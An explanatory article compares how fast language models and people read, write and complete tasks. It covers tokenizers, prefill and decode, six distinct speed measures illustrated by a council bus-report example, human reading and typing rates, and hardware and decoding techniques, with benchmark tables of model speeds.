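# How fast language models read, write and finish tasks compared with people

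## What it means for a model to be faster than a person

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a translation or program code. Chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The models read and write much faster than people do, and companies now give them whole tasks as well as single questions, so it matters how much sooner they finish. The same model on the same job can be many times faster than a person by one measure and no faster by another, because "speed" can mean at least six different things.

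### Tokens, prefill and decode

Before a model can process text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens for its Gemini models.

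The three-quarters rule is a poor fit for some newer models. Anthropic's *Models overview* equates a million tokens with about 750,000 words on Claude Opus 4.6 but about 555,000 on Claude Opus 4.7, which has a new tokenizer. Anthropic said the new tokenizer produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens for the same input, depending on the kind of content. A later model, Claude Sonnet 5, produces about 30% more tokens than its predecessor, according to documentation quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. At 100 tokens a second, Opus 4.6 would write about 75 words a second and Opus 4.7 about 55. Tokens per second are a fair comparison between two models only if their tokenizers split the same text into about the same number of tokens.

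A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole input, many tokens at once, and produces the first token of output. In decode, it produces the rest one at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, describe prefill as limited by computing power and decode as limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data. For each token in decode, the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers set in training) again. This is why a model can read a long document far faster than it could write one. Diffusion models, which *From Tokens to Layers* (2025) excludes, are an exception because they do not write one token after another.

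Many current models also write reasoning tokens to work out an answer before giving it, and a one-line answer can take thousands of them. Users often don't see these tokens, but OpenAI counts them as output and bills for them.

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web search or a program that executes code, whereas a plain chatbot replies and stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the loop as acting, observing the outcome and repeating, and does not count a system without it as an agent. Each pass through the loop, called a step, consists of a model call, an action and its result. In a coding agent, the model writes a command, other software runs it in an isolated environment, and the output becomes part of the input to the next call. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single request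 can set off dozens of model calls before the final answer. Each call has its own prefill and decode, and in a simple loop the model writes nothing while a tool is running.

### Six quantities called speed

Implementers and researchers use "latency", "throughput" and "tokens per second" inconsistently, according to *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a work-in-progress draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Gaikwad adds that the same measure gives different values for the model alone, the online service around it and a whole agent with its tools.

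A model's measured speed depends on whether the wait before its first token is counted. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes an "output speed" in tokens per second. This figure has included the wait since 3 November 2026, according to the company's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*. If a model produces nothing for 5 seconds and then writes 1,000 tokens in 10 seconds, counting the wait lowers its speed from 100 tokens per second to about 67.

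An example shows how these quantities differ. A council officer needs a ten-page report, about 5,000 words, on whether the town should buy electric buses. She can give the job to a colleague or to an agent. Two of the figures come from Artificial Analysis, which in September 2026 listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 69 tokens a second on its fastest setting and 2.27 seconds to the first token of an answer on its most responsive setting. No single setting achieved both, so the example slightly overstates the model's speed. It rounds these figures to 70 tokens a second and 2.5 seconds. All the other figures are invented.

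*Generation rate* is the number of tokens a model outputs per second for one user, once output has begun. At three quarters of a word per token, 70 tokens a second is about 3,150 words a minute. At that rate, the report's roughly 6,700 tokens take 95 seconds to write. Claude Opus 4.7's tokenizer would split the same report into about 9,000 tokens, which would take a little over two minutes.

*Response latency* is the time from sending a request to receiving the first usable output. What counts as usable varies. Artificial Analysis reports the time to the first token and the time to the first answer token separately, because a reasoning model may start by writing reasoning that is no use to someone waiting for an answer. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the relevant measure for code completion is the time to the last token, since half a suggestion is of little use. Here the first usable output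 is an outline, which the agent shows the officer one minute after her request, having first written about 4,000 reasoning tokens.

*Completion time* is the wall-clock time from when the worker gets the instruction until it stops, whether or not the result is any good. Suppose the agent takes 40 steps and writes 42,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, search queries and text that it later replaces. Writing takes 600 seconds. The tools take 20 seconds per step, or 800 seconds, and the waits at the start of each call add 100 seconds. The total is 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, and writing the final text takes about 6% of that time.

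A published "time per task" may not be the time a task takes to finish. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* divides the tokens a task uses by the model's output speed, which leaves out the time that tools take to run. For the bus report, this calculation would give under 12 minutes.

*Time to an accepted result* is the wall-clock time until a result meets the required standard, including failures, checks and retries. The officer spends 40 minutes checking the draft, finds that the battery prices are out of date and sends it back. The second run takes 15 minutes, her second check takes 25, and fixing the remaining problems by hand takes 10. This brings the total to 1 hour 55 minutes.

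*Attention time* is the time a person spends instructing the model, waiting on it, and checking and repairing its work. The officer spent 15 minutes writing the brief. Her total attention time, including the two checks and the repairs, was an hour and a half, assuming she did something else while the agent ran.

*Lead time* is the calendar time from the decision to do something until the result is in use. The committee that will vote on the buses has its next meeting in ten days.

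Comparing the agent with the colleague requires a speed ratio, which is the human's time divided by the model's time, both measured in the same way on the same work. For generation rates, the ratio is the model's rate divided by the human's. The colleague in the example types 40 words a minute, sends an outline after an hour and finishes in an eight-hour working day. The officer's check and the colleague's corrections take half an hour each.

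| Quantity | Agent | Colleague | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation rate | 3,150 words a minute | 40 words a minute | 79 |
| Response latency | 1 minute | 1 hour | 60 |
| Completion time | 25 minutes | 8 hours | 19 |
| Time to an accepted result | 1 hour 55 minutes | 9 hours | 4.7 |
| Attention time (the officer's) | 1 hour 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 0.5 |
| Lead time | 10 days | 10 days | 1 |

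A speed ratio is meaningful only if both times come from the same row. Dividing the colleague's eight hours by the model's 95 seconds of writing gives about 300, which does not describe any actual difference in speed. A model's time horizon is also easy to misread. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Although it is given in minutes or hours, it measures how difficult the work is, and the model's own running time may be quite different.

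A model that leads on one measure does not necessarily lead on another. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in November 2026, Tiny Aya Global had the shortest time to first answer token, at 0.19 seconds, while GPT-6 Luna on its low setting had the shortest time per task, at 0.6 minutes.

### What the model replaces

The attention-time row depends on what the officer would have done without the agent, which the table doesn't show. Using the agent takes twice as much of her own time as briefing a colleague. If she would otherwise have written the report herself, in the same eight hours, the agent would have cut her time to less than a fifth.

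The best evidence on how quickly agents must respond in practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), first released in December 2025. The researchers interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, then based their main survey results on the 86 systems that were in production or on trial with users. The survey asked how long a response may take. Of the 53 systems with an answer, 66% allowed minutes or longer, and 17% had no set limit.

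The interviews show why so many of the agents can be slow. Teams said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to someone on the team, especially where staff are short and the job is secondary to their main duties. One such agent prepares requests for insurance approval on behalf of clinicians, and another helps software engineers resolve incidents. In 15 of the 20 cases, the agent could run without anyone waiting for it, and some teams saved up requests and processed them hourly or overnight. When a batch runs overnight, a higher generation rate makes almost no difference to the user.

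Five of the 20 cases needed answers in real time, including two voice systems. A caller compares a voice agent with a person who replies at once, so a delay that nobody would notice in an insurance form disrupts the conversation. The teams building these systems named latency as their top challenge and were still working to match the pace of human speech. For them the relevant measure is response latency, and finishing a task ten times faster than a colleague would not help. But only about 15% of the deployed systems in the survey treated latency as a problem that blocked deployment and needed fixing immediately.

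The study is good evidence of what delays people will accept, but much weaker evidence of how much faster agents are. The factor of ten is the practitioners' own estimate, and only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with existing software or human work. "Giving the job to someone on the team" probably includes the hours the job waits until a busy colleague can start it, so the estimate mixes working time with waiting time. The five minutes also cover only the time until the agent responds. They leave out any time people then spend checking the output, and 74% of the systems for which teams answered the evaluation question relied on such checks. The sample leans towards teams whose agents had reached deployment, and the data end in November 2025, several generations of models ago.

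Pan and colleagues report that the teams they interviewed commonly judge productivity by total time to completion. This is a better measure than tokens per second because it is closer to what an employer cares about.

### The argument from fast text to fast work

Much of the expectation that models will speed up work rests on an argument that people seldom spell out. It has five premises:

1. Models read and write many times faster than people.
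2. A task's time goes mostly on reading and writing.
3. The model writes about as much as the task needs.
4. Its first attempt is good enough.
5. Nobody else has to spend time before the result can be used.

Conclusion: the model finishes the task as many times sooner.

The first premise is about rates. The second and third are needed to infer completion time from those rates, the fourth to infer the time to an accepted result, and the fifth to infer the time to a result in use. In the bus report, only the first clearly holds. Typing 5,000 words takes the colleague about two of the eight hours, and how much of the rest is spent reading, rather than thinking or phoning a bus company, is unknown. The agent writes six times as many tokens as the report contains, its first draft fails, and the officer loses an hour and a half. The speed ratio falls from 79 to 19 and then to 4.7, a factor of about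 four each time.

The example is invented, and the loss in a real task could be much smaller, or larger. If a premise is false, we can't infer the ratio for the task from the ratio for text, so we have to time the task itself. But a false premise doesn't prove that the model is slow. For instance, premise 2 fails for a task that is mostly arithmetic, yet an agent that can run a program may beat a person by more than its writing speed would suggest.

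Premise 1 also contains two numbers, a model's speed advantage over a person at reading and its advantage at writing, and these may differ. If either advantage carries over to a task such as searching a thousand pages for one clause, it should be the reading advantage.

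## Reading speed of people and models

### How fast people read

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults reading English silently averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which has shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. Reading aloud was slower, averaging 183 words a minute across 77 studies. The participants were mostly university students, so the average for all adults may be lower. In one study that tested both groups, students read at 248 words a minute and a community sample at 218.

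Psychologists had long put the normal reading rate at about 300 words a minute. Brysbaert traces that number to tests that used short or easy texts, or unusually good readers. In 1901 Edmund Huey timed 20 university students on single pages of a novel and got 321 and 355 words a minute. A widely cited table by the eye-movement researcher Keith Rayner averaged 308, but it covered only ten readers, apparently undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Larger studies that Rayner co-wrote in the same period found rates of 190 to 265.

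The eye limits how far anyone can go beyond these rates. A reader sees seven or eight letters clearly each time the eye stops, and it stops four or five times a second. Seven letters and four stops a second give about 280 words a minute. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a 2016 review of speed reading by Rayner and colleagues, found a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Brysbaert cites it for the conclusion that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. At lower speeds, the evidence is mixed. *Reading Speed, Comprehension and Eye Movements While Reading Japanese Novels* describes an early experiment in which people retained significantly more when they slowed from about 300 words a minute to 150, but in other studies mild time pressure improved comprehension.

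Careful reading is slower. The reading researcher Ronald Carver estimated that people read at 200 words a minute when learning a text well enough to pass a multiple-choice test and 138 when memorising it, compared with 450 when skimming and 650 when scanning for a word. He also put normal reading at 300, so these figures may be high. For professional text, the most direct measurement is in *Reading and skimming clinical information*, in which medical students read short patient cases at 202 words a minute and skimmed them at 471. Rates for contracts and code review are harder to find, but looking for errors takes longer than ordinary reading. In the eye-tracking study *One page of text*, people checking spelling spent much longer on a page than people just reading it.

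A reviewer reading at 202 words a minute takes 25 minutes to read the 5,000-word bus report once, which is partly why reviewers can fall behind a model that writes it in a minute and a half.

### Why a model reads faster than it writes

In prefill, the model passes all the input tokens through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. One part of a layer works on each token separately, and another part, called attention, lets each token draw on information from the tokens before it. Attention needs only the previous layer's results, which are ready for every token, so the chips can fetch a layer's weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together.

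During decode, the model runs through its whole stack of layers again for each new token. It avoids repeating earlier work by storing intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, which it fills during prefill, as *VPP* (2026) explains.

Dividing the length of the input by the time to first token gives an effective reading rate. vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models, reported in 2026 that one deployment of the Qwen 3.5 397B model took under a second to produce its first token on 10,000-token prompts. Taking the full second:

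- 10,000 tokens × 0.75 words per token = 7,500 words
- 7,500 words a second × 60 = 450,000 words a minute
- 450,000 ÷ 238 ≈ 1,900 times the human rate

The same deployment wrote at up to 163 tokens a second when serving one user, so it would take about a minute to write what it read in a second.

This calculation understates reading speed on short prompts, because the time to first token also includes network delays, queueing and writing the first token. These delays matter less on longer prompts. The research group Epoch AI timed several models, with reasoning switched off, on prompts from about 50,000 tokens up to 850,000 or more. The figures below come from the curve it fitted to each model's times.

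| Model | Time to first token, 50,000 tokens | Time to first token, 850,000 tokens | Tokens read per second, 850,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.9 s | 11.2 s | 76,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1 s | 11.5 s | 74,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.3 s | 15.1 s | 56,000 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.8 s | 20.2 s | 42,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 s | 27.3 s | 31,000 |

At three quarters of a word per token, 850,000 tokens hold about 640,000 words. A person reading 238 words a minute would need 45 hours to read them. The models are roughly 6,000 to 14,000 times faster. For a Claude model whose tokenizer resembles that of Opus 4.7, this advantage would be about a quarter smaller.

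Operators can also make a model read faster by adding machines. In *Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024), doubling the number of machines halved the time Llama 3 405B took to read a long enough prompt. With eight machines, it read 128,000 tokens, or 300 to 400 book pages, in 5.85 seconds.

### Rereading and very long inputs

Prompt caching lets a model answer a second question about a document without processing it all again, much as a person who has just read a contract can answer another question without rereading it. The provider keeps the KV cache from the first request, and if a later request opens with exactly the same tokens, prefill starts where the stored text ends. A follow-up question of 1,000 tokens about a 100,000-token document then requires prefill for 1,000 tokens instead of 101,000. Even a small change near the beginning prevents reuse of everything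 after it. In its tests, Epoch AI put a new 16-digit number early in each prompt so that the model had to process the rest from scratch.

Prices give some idea of how much caching saves. For Claude Opus 5, Epoch AI lists cached input at $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $6.25 for new input that the provider stores for five minutes. Caching matters most for agents, whose history grows with every step and goes back to the model on each call. A long history still adds work, though, because each new token has to draw on everything in the cache.

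Attention also makes very long inputs disproportionately slow. If every token attends to all the tokens before it, an input of n tokens involves about n²/2 pairs, so doubling the input quadruples the attention work. The rest of the work grows in proportion to length. *No Request Left Behind* (2024) reports that the work on individual tokens takes most of the time early in prefill, and attention becomes the bottleneck as the cache grows.

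Epoch AI's curve for GPT-5.6 Terra shows both parts. With x as the input length in millions of tokens, the time to first token in seconds is about

0.65 + 5.54x + 8.03x²

At 100,000 tokens, the squared term adds less than a tenth of a second. It becomes larger than the linear term at about 690,000 tokens, and at 850,000 it accounts for 5.8 of the 11.2 seconds. Claude Sonnet 5's times grew almost linearly, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that Anthropic relies less on full attention. Several open models, including Qwen 3.5, replace most of their full-attention layers with ones that need less computation. OpenAI charges double for input on GPT-5.6 requests longer than 272,000 tokens, whereas Anthropic's price per token stays the same. Up to a million tokens, the slowdown makes little difference to the comparison with a person, who would still need days to read a text that long.

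### How much the model understands

A model can process a text quickly without being able to use what is in it. Epoch AI's prompts consisted of text from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, and ended with an instruction to reply with the single word "OK". In most of the studies in Brysbaert's meta-analysis, participants were asked questions about the text afterwards. The ratios above therefore compare people who had to understand what they read with models that didn't have to.

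Question-answering tests show how much the best models miss. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,452 questions about real PDFs. Each model answered them with no document, with only the pages that contained the answer, with three pages chosen by a search tool, and with the whole document. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 81.7% when given the right pages and 79.1% when given the whole document. GPT-6 Astra fell from 80.2% to 75.4%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash from 70.5% to 46.1%.

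For the strongest models, most errors remain even when they are given the right page. Tables are a large part of the problem. Adding human transcriptions of the tables to the same pages raised accuracy on table questions by 13 to 14 points. Having to search probably lowers accuracy more than these averages suggest, because a third of the full dataset's questions are about single-page charts, which require no searching. The models read longer documents in batches and then combined their findings, so the time for a single prefill doesn't measure how long this reading took.

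Scores are much lower when the evidence is scattered. *XL-DocBench* (2026) contains 1,519 questions about professional documents averaging 297 pages, and nearly three quarters of the questions need evidence from more than one page. The best system, which combined GPT-5.4 with a search procedure, answered 44.0% correctly. The best model given the text directly, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 39.8% correctly. No system got more than 31% on questions that required checking whether a set of items was fully covered, while the best system got 55% on questions about what would follow if some fact were different. Accuracy fell as documents got longer, even for models whose input limit was far above the average document's length.

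The researchers removed questions that turned out to be too easy, so 44% would be a poor estimate of accuracy on everyday questions. Both models are now several releases old, but newer models also struggle with demanding material. On Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA*, which tests reasoning over long and fragmented medical records, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra had a pass rate of 41.7%.

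Neither result shows how well a person would have done, but *PRELUDE* (2025), a test of whole-book comprehension, includes a human score. People answered 82% of a 100-question sample correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored more than 15 percentage points lower. Newer models may have closed the gap. The people tended to form a hypothesis, look for the relevant passage and revise, rather than simply read from beginning to end.

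Famous books also complicate such tests because a model may have learned about them in training. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two 2025 models wrote with and without the text of 25 well-known books. The summaries written with the text were usually better, but for some works, including *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, those written from memory were often better. A good answer about *Hamlet* is therefore weak evidence that the model used the copy it had just processed.

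### What people retain

People also forget much of what they read. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. Some tasks involved reading a short story or an encyclopedia passage and then answering questions about it from memory. The models scored close to the maximum on all ten tasks. In the simplest task, people repeated an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model repeated 20, the longest list in the test.

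The comparison favours the models because only the models still had access to the material while answering. When the researchers made the models reduce the material to four short notes and answer from those alone, their scores moved closer to human scores on many tasks. A person who can keep the document open would also do much better than these results imply, but would spend time looking things up.

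Over longer periods, people remember the general meaning of a text better than its wording. A lawyer who read a contract last month may still remember that something in it looked odd. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) cites earlier research in which people recalled 10 to 25 percent of a day's details after one night. A model has the exact words while they remain in its input. Once they are gone, it ordinarily keeps nothing from them unless someone has saved the text or notes on it.

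### How far the reading advantage goes

Premise 1 holds for reading as a claim about rates, whichever human baseline is used. A model reading 450,000 words a minute is about 3,300 times as fast as someone memorising a text at Carver's rate and about 700 times as fast as someone scanning it for a word.

There is no equally good ratio for reading with understanding, because none of these tests measured how long people and models took to reach the same accuracy. A model that had to read a document ten times would still be 190 times faster than a person who read it once. But rereading helps only if it corrects errors, and a model that misreads a table may misread it every time.

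How much of this speed advantage people can use depends on the question. At the density of the *XL-DocBench* documents, a thousand pages contain about 770,000 tokens, which all the models in the table above could process in under half a minute. If a lawyer is looking for a clause that is in those pages, the model can point to it and the lawyer can quickly check it. But if the clause isn't there, the lawyer has to rely on the model's report that it is missing. On the *XL-DocBench* questions whose answers were missing from the documents, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 67% of the time, and one search-based system using GPT-5.4 was right 22% of the time. A lawyer who needs to be certain might therefore still have to read much of the file.

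After reading a document, a model also has to write its answer, which can take longer. In the Qwen deployment, reading a 10,000-token document would take about one second, and writing a 500-token answer based on it would take about three seconds.

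## Writing speed of people and models

### How fast people write

People write more slowly than they read, and the gap depends on what counts as writing. Speaking a sentence is faster than copying it at a keyboard, copying is faster than composing, and writing a page fit to publish is slowest.

Audiobook narrators speak at about 150 to 160 words a minute. Dictation is about as fast. In one experiment, people entered set English phrases on a phone at 153 words a minute by voice and 52 on the touchscreen keyboard.

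People copy-typing at a computer average nearly the same speed as on that touchscreen. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) timed 168,960 volunteers on a typing website. Each volunteer memorised and typed 15 sentences, one at a time, as quickly and accurately as possible. They averaged 52 words a minute. The slowest tenth typed fewer than about 26 and the fastest tenth more than about 78, with a few above 120. Most of the volunteers were young, and 72% had taken a typing course, so the average for all adults may be lower. According to Aalto University's *The traits of fast typists discovered by analysing 136 million keystrokes*, most computer users type between 30 and 60 words a minute.

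A typist's "word" is any five characters, including spaces. *Text Entry Systems* traces this convention to about 1905. A token averages four characters, which is 0.8 of a typist's word and 0.75 of an ordinary word. The difference is too small to matter here.

Typing is slower than speaking because each word takes about five key presses. The volunteers averaged 0.24 seconds between presses, or 1.2 seconds a word, while someone speaking at 150 words a minute takes 0.4 seconds a word. Fast typists halve the time between presses, partly by pressing the next key before they release the last one.

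Copying tests leave out the time it takes to think of something to write. Vertanen and Kristensson (2014) explain in *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task* that researchers do this on purpose, because thinking time varies so much that it would hide differences between keyboards. In 1999 Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues found that ordinary computer users copied text at 32.5 words a minute and composed it at 19.0. Copying was therefore 1.7 times as fast, and composing added about 1.3 seconds to each word. These users copied much more slowly than the volunteers of 2018, so comparing their composing speed with the volunteers' 52 words a minute overstates how much composing slows people down.

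The time that composing adds also depends on the text. Vertanen and Kristensson analysed results from 181 people asked to copy short phone messages, reply to them and invent their own. Inventing a message was only modestly slower than copying one. Telling a friend that the train is late takes little planning, but a paragraph comparing two kinds of bus battery may need much more.

People produce finished text even more slowly because they throw away much of what they write. Murray, Arnott and colleagues, in *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor*, had people compose documents by dictating at full speed. A typist transcribed their speech on a shorthand machine, though half the participants thought they were talking to a computer. They composed at 7.9 words a minute, and only 38% of the words they spoke reached the final document. If the rate counts only the surviving words,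 the participants spoke about 21 words a minute, a seventh of normal speaking pace. Pausing, planning and editing would account for most of the remaining time. The editing commands were primitive, so a modern word processor might have made them faster.

Professionals usually measure their writing output by the day. As a rule of thumb, translators often plan on 2,000 to 3,000 words a day. Over eight hours that is about four to six words a minute, including time for looking up terms, revising and taking breaks. Someone who composed at 19 words a minute all day would produce about 9,000 words, but few writers produce that much. The colleague who writes the 5,000-word bus report in eight hours averages about ten words a minute.

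### Why decoding takes time

During decode, each token needs its own pass through the model, and each pass takes at least as long as reading the weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and its chip can read 3.5 trillion bytes a second, a pass takes at least 20 milliseconds. The model can then write at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply.

Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, so the hardware has fewer weights to read. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets developers make a model larger without slowing each pass in proportion.

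The arithmetic takes time as well. A pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each layer needs the result of the layer before it, so the multiplications in different layers can't all run at once. Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, estimated the time for a typical large model:

- 100 layers × 2 multiplications in series = 200 multiplications
- 200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds a pass
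- 1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens a second

The result depends heavily on the 100 microseconds, which is roughly how long Nvidia's A100 chip takes to do a multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip. A small multiplication can finish in about 4.5 microseconds. Two hundred of those would take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second if reading the weights took no time.

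Fifty tokens a second was therefore an estimate of how fast an operator could serve a model while keeping its chips busy, and faster service was physically possible. The estimate was reasonable for early 2024, and Erdil used it to explain why companies weren't serving large models much faster. A model with fewer layers would have been faster but usually somewhat worse.

### Ways past 50 tokens a second

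Newer chips and better software have shortened each pass. A chip takes a fixed time to launch each operation, however small. vLLM's engineers found that launches, not arithmetic, limited the speed of DeepSeek V3.2 in a deployment serving one user. They merged small operations, aiming to cut the launches per layer from about 33 to about ten. On four of Nvidia's GB200 chips, this raised the speed from 86 to 109 tokens a second. On eight newer B300 chips, the model reached 125 tokens a second, or 8 milliseconds a pass.

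Splitting the model across several chips also helps. If each of eight chips holds an eighth of every layer, each reads only an eighth of the weights, and all eight read at once. Eight separate copies of the model would serve more users but wouldn't speed up any one answer. Chips that share a model have to combine their results many times in every pass, so a model split over twice as many chips seldom runs twice as fast. When vLLM's engineers first profiled Qwen 3.5 397B, combining results took roughly half of decode time.

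*Speculative decoding* produces more than one token per pass. A small, fast model, or an extra module in the main model, drafts the next few tokens. The main model then processes the whole draft in parallel, as it would an input, and keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects. Done properly, this doesn't change the quality of the output. In the DeepSeek deployment, the software drafted one token ahead and the model accepted about 90% of the drafts, so each pass produced about 1.9 tokens. That should have raised the speed from 125 to about 238 tokens a second, and the measured speed was 234. Drafting three tokens ahead and moving prefill to separate chips raised it to 262.

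The gain is larger when the text is more predictable. Drafted tokens are more likely to be correct in the closing lines of a standard letter than in an unusual argument, so Artificial Analysis uses varied prompts in its speed tests. vLLM's highest figure, 326 tokens a second for MiniMax-M2.5, came from a test that treated every drafted token as correct. It is an upper limit for that set-up, and users would see lower speeds.

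Other companies have changed where the weights are stored. Nvidia's large chips keep them in separate memory beside the processor, but the chipmaker Cerebras puts memory on the processor itself, where the weights can be read much faster. Willison describes its chip as 57 times the size of an Nvidia H100, with 44 gigabytes of memory. In August 2024 Cerebras offered the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 at 450 tokens a second, and by October it had raised the speed to about 2,000. It later reported 969 tokens a second for the 405-billion-weight version. At two bytes per weight, that model takes up 810 gigabytes, so storing all of it in on-chip memory would take at least 19 chips.

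OpenAI now uses the same hardware. Its GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a coding model released in February 2026, ran at about 1,000 tokens a second at launch and over 1,200 soon afterwards. Spark is fast partly because it is smaller than the standard GPT-5.3-Codex. When Willison asked both to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the standard model was much slower but drew a much better pelican. IntuitionLabs' *Measuring AI Serving Performance* quotes Cerebras as offering a later, larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens a second in a mode that OpenAI calls Ultrafast.

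The Canadian start-up Taalas has built a chip for a single model, the smallest Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights. The chip runs it at 17,000 tokens a second, or about 765,000 words a minute. The model is far less capable than current ones because it dates from July 2024 and Taalas heavily compressed its weights to fit them on the chip.

*Diffusion models* can write several tokens at once instead of one after another. In a common design, the model starts with a block of blanks and predicts all of them in one pass. It keeps some of the predictions and makes further passes over the remaining blanks until the text is complete. If a block of 100 tokens takes ten passes, the model produces an average of ten tokens per pass. Google's experimental Gemini Diffusion ran at 857 tokens a second when Willison tried it in May 2025. Its successor DiffusionGemma, whose weights are public, returned 2,409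 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or about 550 a second.

Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, the two fastest models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in early November 2026, are both diffusion models. Celeris-1 wrote 1,581 tokens a second and Mercury 2.5 wrote 1,178. The leaderboard gave neither a score for intelligence, so it doesn't show how much quality users give up for the speed. *Diffusion Models Are Making the Case That LLMs Don't Have to Generate* reports Celeris's claim that its model scored 75.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

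### Speed for one user and total output

An operator's chips can serve many users in the same pass, reading each layer's weights once and applying them to the next token of every user's answer. As long as the chips have spare arithmetic capacity, another user adds little to the time the pass takes. Erdil's limit of 50 tokens a second therefore applies to each answer, not to the chips' total output. With enough users, though, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and the chips also have to read each user's KV cache, so the pass takes longer and every answer slows down.

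vLLM's tests of Qwen 3.5 397B give an idea of the size of this trade. One user alone got 163 tokens a second. With 256 requests running at once, the deployment completed 7.33 requests a second, so each request took about 35 seconds. vLLM doesn't give the length of the answers. If they averaged 1,000 tokens, the chips produced about 7,300 tokens a second in total, but each user received only about 29. The chips would then have had 45 times the output at less than a fifth of the speed for each user.

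The chips cost about the same in both cases, so in this example a token for the lone user would cost 45 times as much to produce as one for a user in the crowd. Commercial services operate somewhere between these extremes. A *fast mode* shares the chips among fewer people, which raises the cost of each token. Operators can also use faster hardware, which costs more.

| Service | Speed compared with standard | Price compared with standard |
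|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Kimi K2 turbo, launch price, August 2025 | 4 times | 2 times |
| Kimi K2 turbo, from September 2025 | 4 times | 4 times |

These prices reflect what customers will pay and how badly a company wants them, as well as what the extra speed costs to provide. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, started from only 10 tokens a second, and speeding up a model that slow probably costs little. Anthropic has kept the fast option for newer models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists a fast mode for Claude Opus 5 at roughly 2.5 times its standard speed.

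Whether a fast mode is worth buying depends on the value of the time it saves. The agent in the bus example writes 42,000 tokens in ten minutes. At Opus 4.6's prices, those tokens would cost $1.05 normally and $6.30 in fast mode, which would write them in four minutes. The council would pay an extra $5.25 to save six minutes, or about $52 an hour, before counting input, which also costs six times as much. The tools would run no faster, so the whole job would still take 19 minutes, down from 25. If the officer is doing something else in the meantime, saving six minutes may be worth nothing to her.

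For overnight batches the operator can do the opposite, packing the chips with work and charging less.

### Generation rates from 2023 to 2026

Published speeds come from different tests, and some are only implied by a company's comparison with a competitor. Cerebras said that its 969 tokens a second was 18 times as fast as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12 times as fast as GPT-4o, and the table below uses those ratios to calculate the two models' rates. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from a similar comparison by the coding company Windsurf, which Willison quotes. The rate for GPT-4 is Erdil's upper limit.

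Artificial Analysis measured the 2026 figures. It recorded about 91 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5 while the model was available that June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The September figures come from its *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*, and the November figures come from its leaderboard. The words in brackets show how much each model was set to reason before answering.

| Model | Date | Tokens a second | Words a minute |
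|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | no more than about 50 | no more than about 2,250 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | late 2024 | 54 | 2,400 |
| GPT-4o | late 2024 | 81 | 3,600 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 73 | 3,300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 91 | 4,100 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | September 2026 | 52 | 2,300 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | September 2026 | 54 | 2,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | November 2026 | 67 | 3,000 |
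| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | November 2026 | 89 | 4,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | November 2026 | 94 | 4,200 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 30 | 1,400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | November 2026 | 235 | 10,600 |
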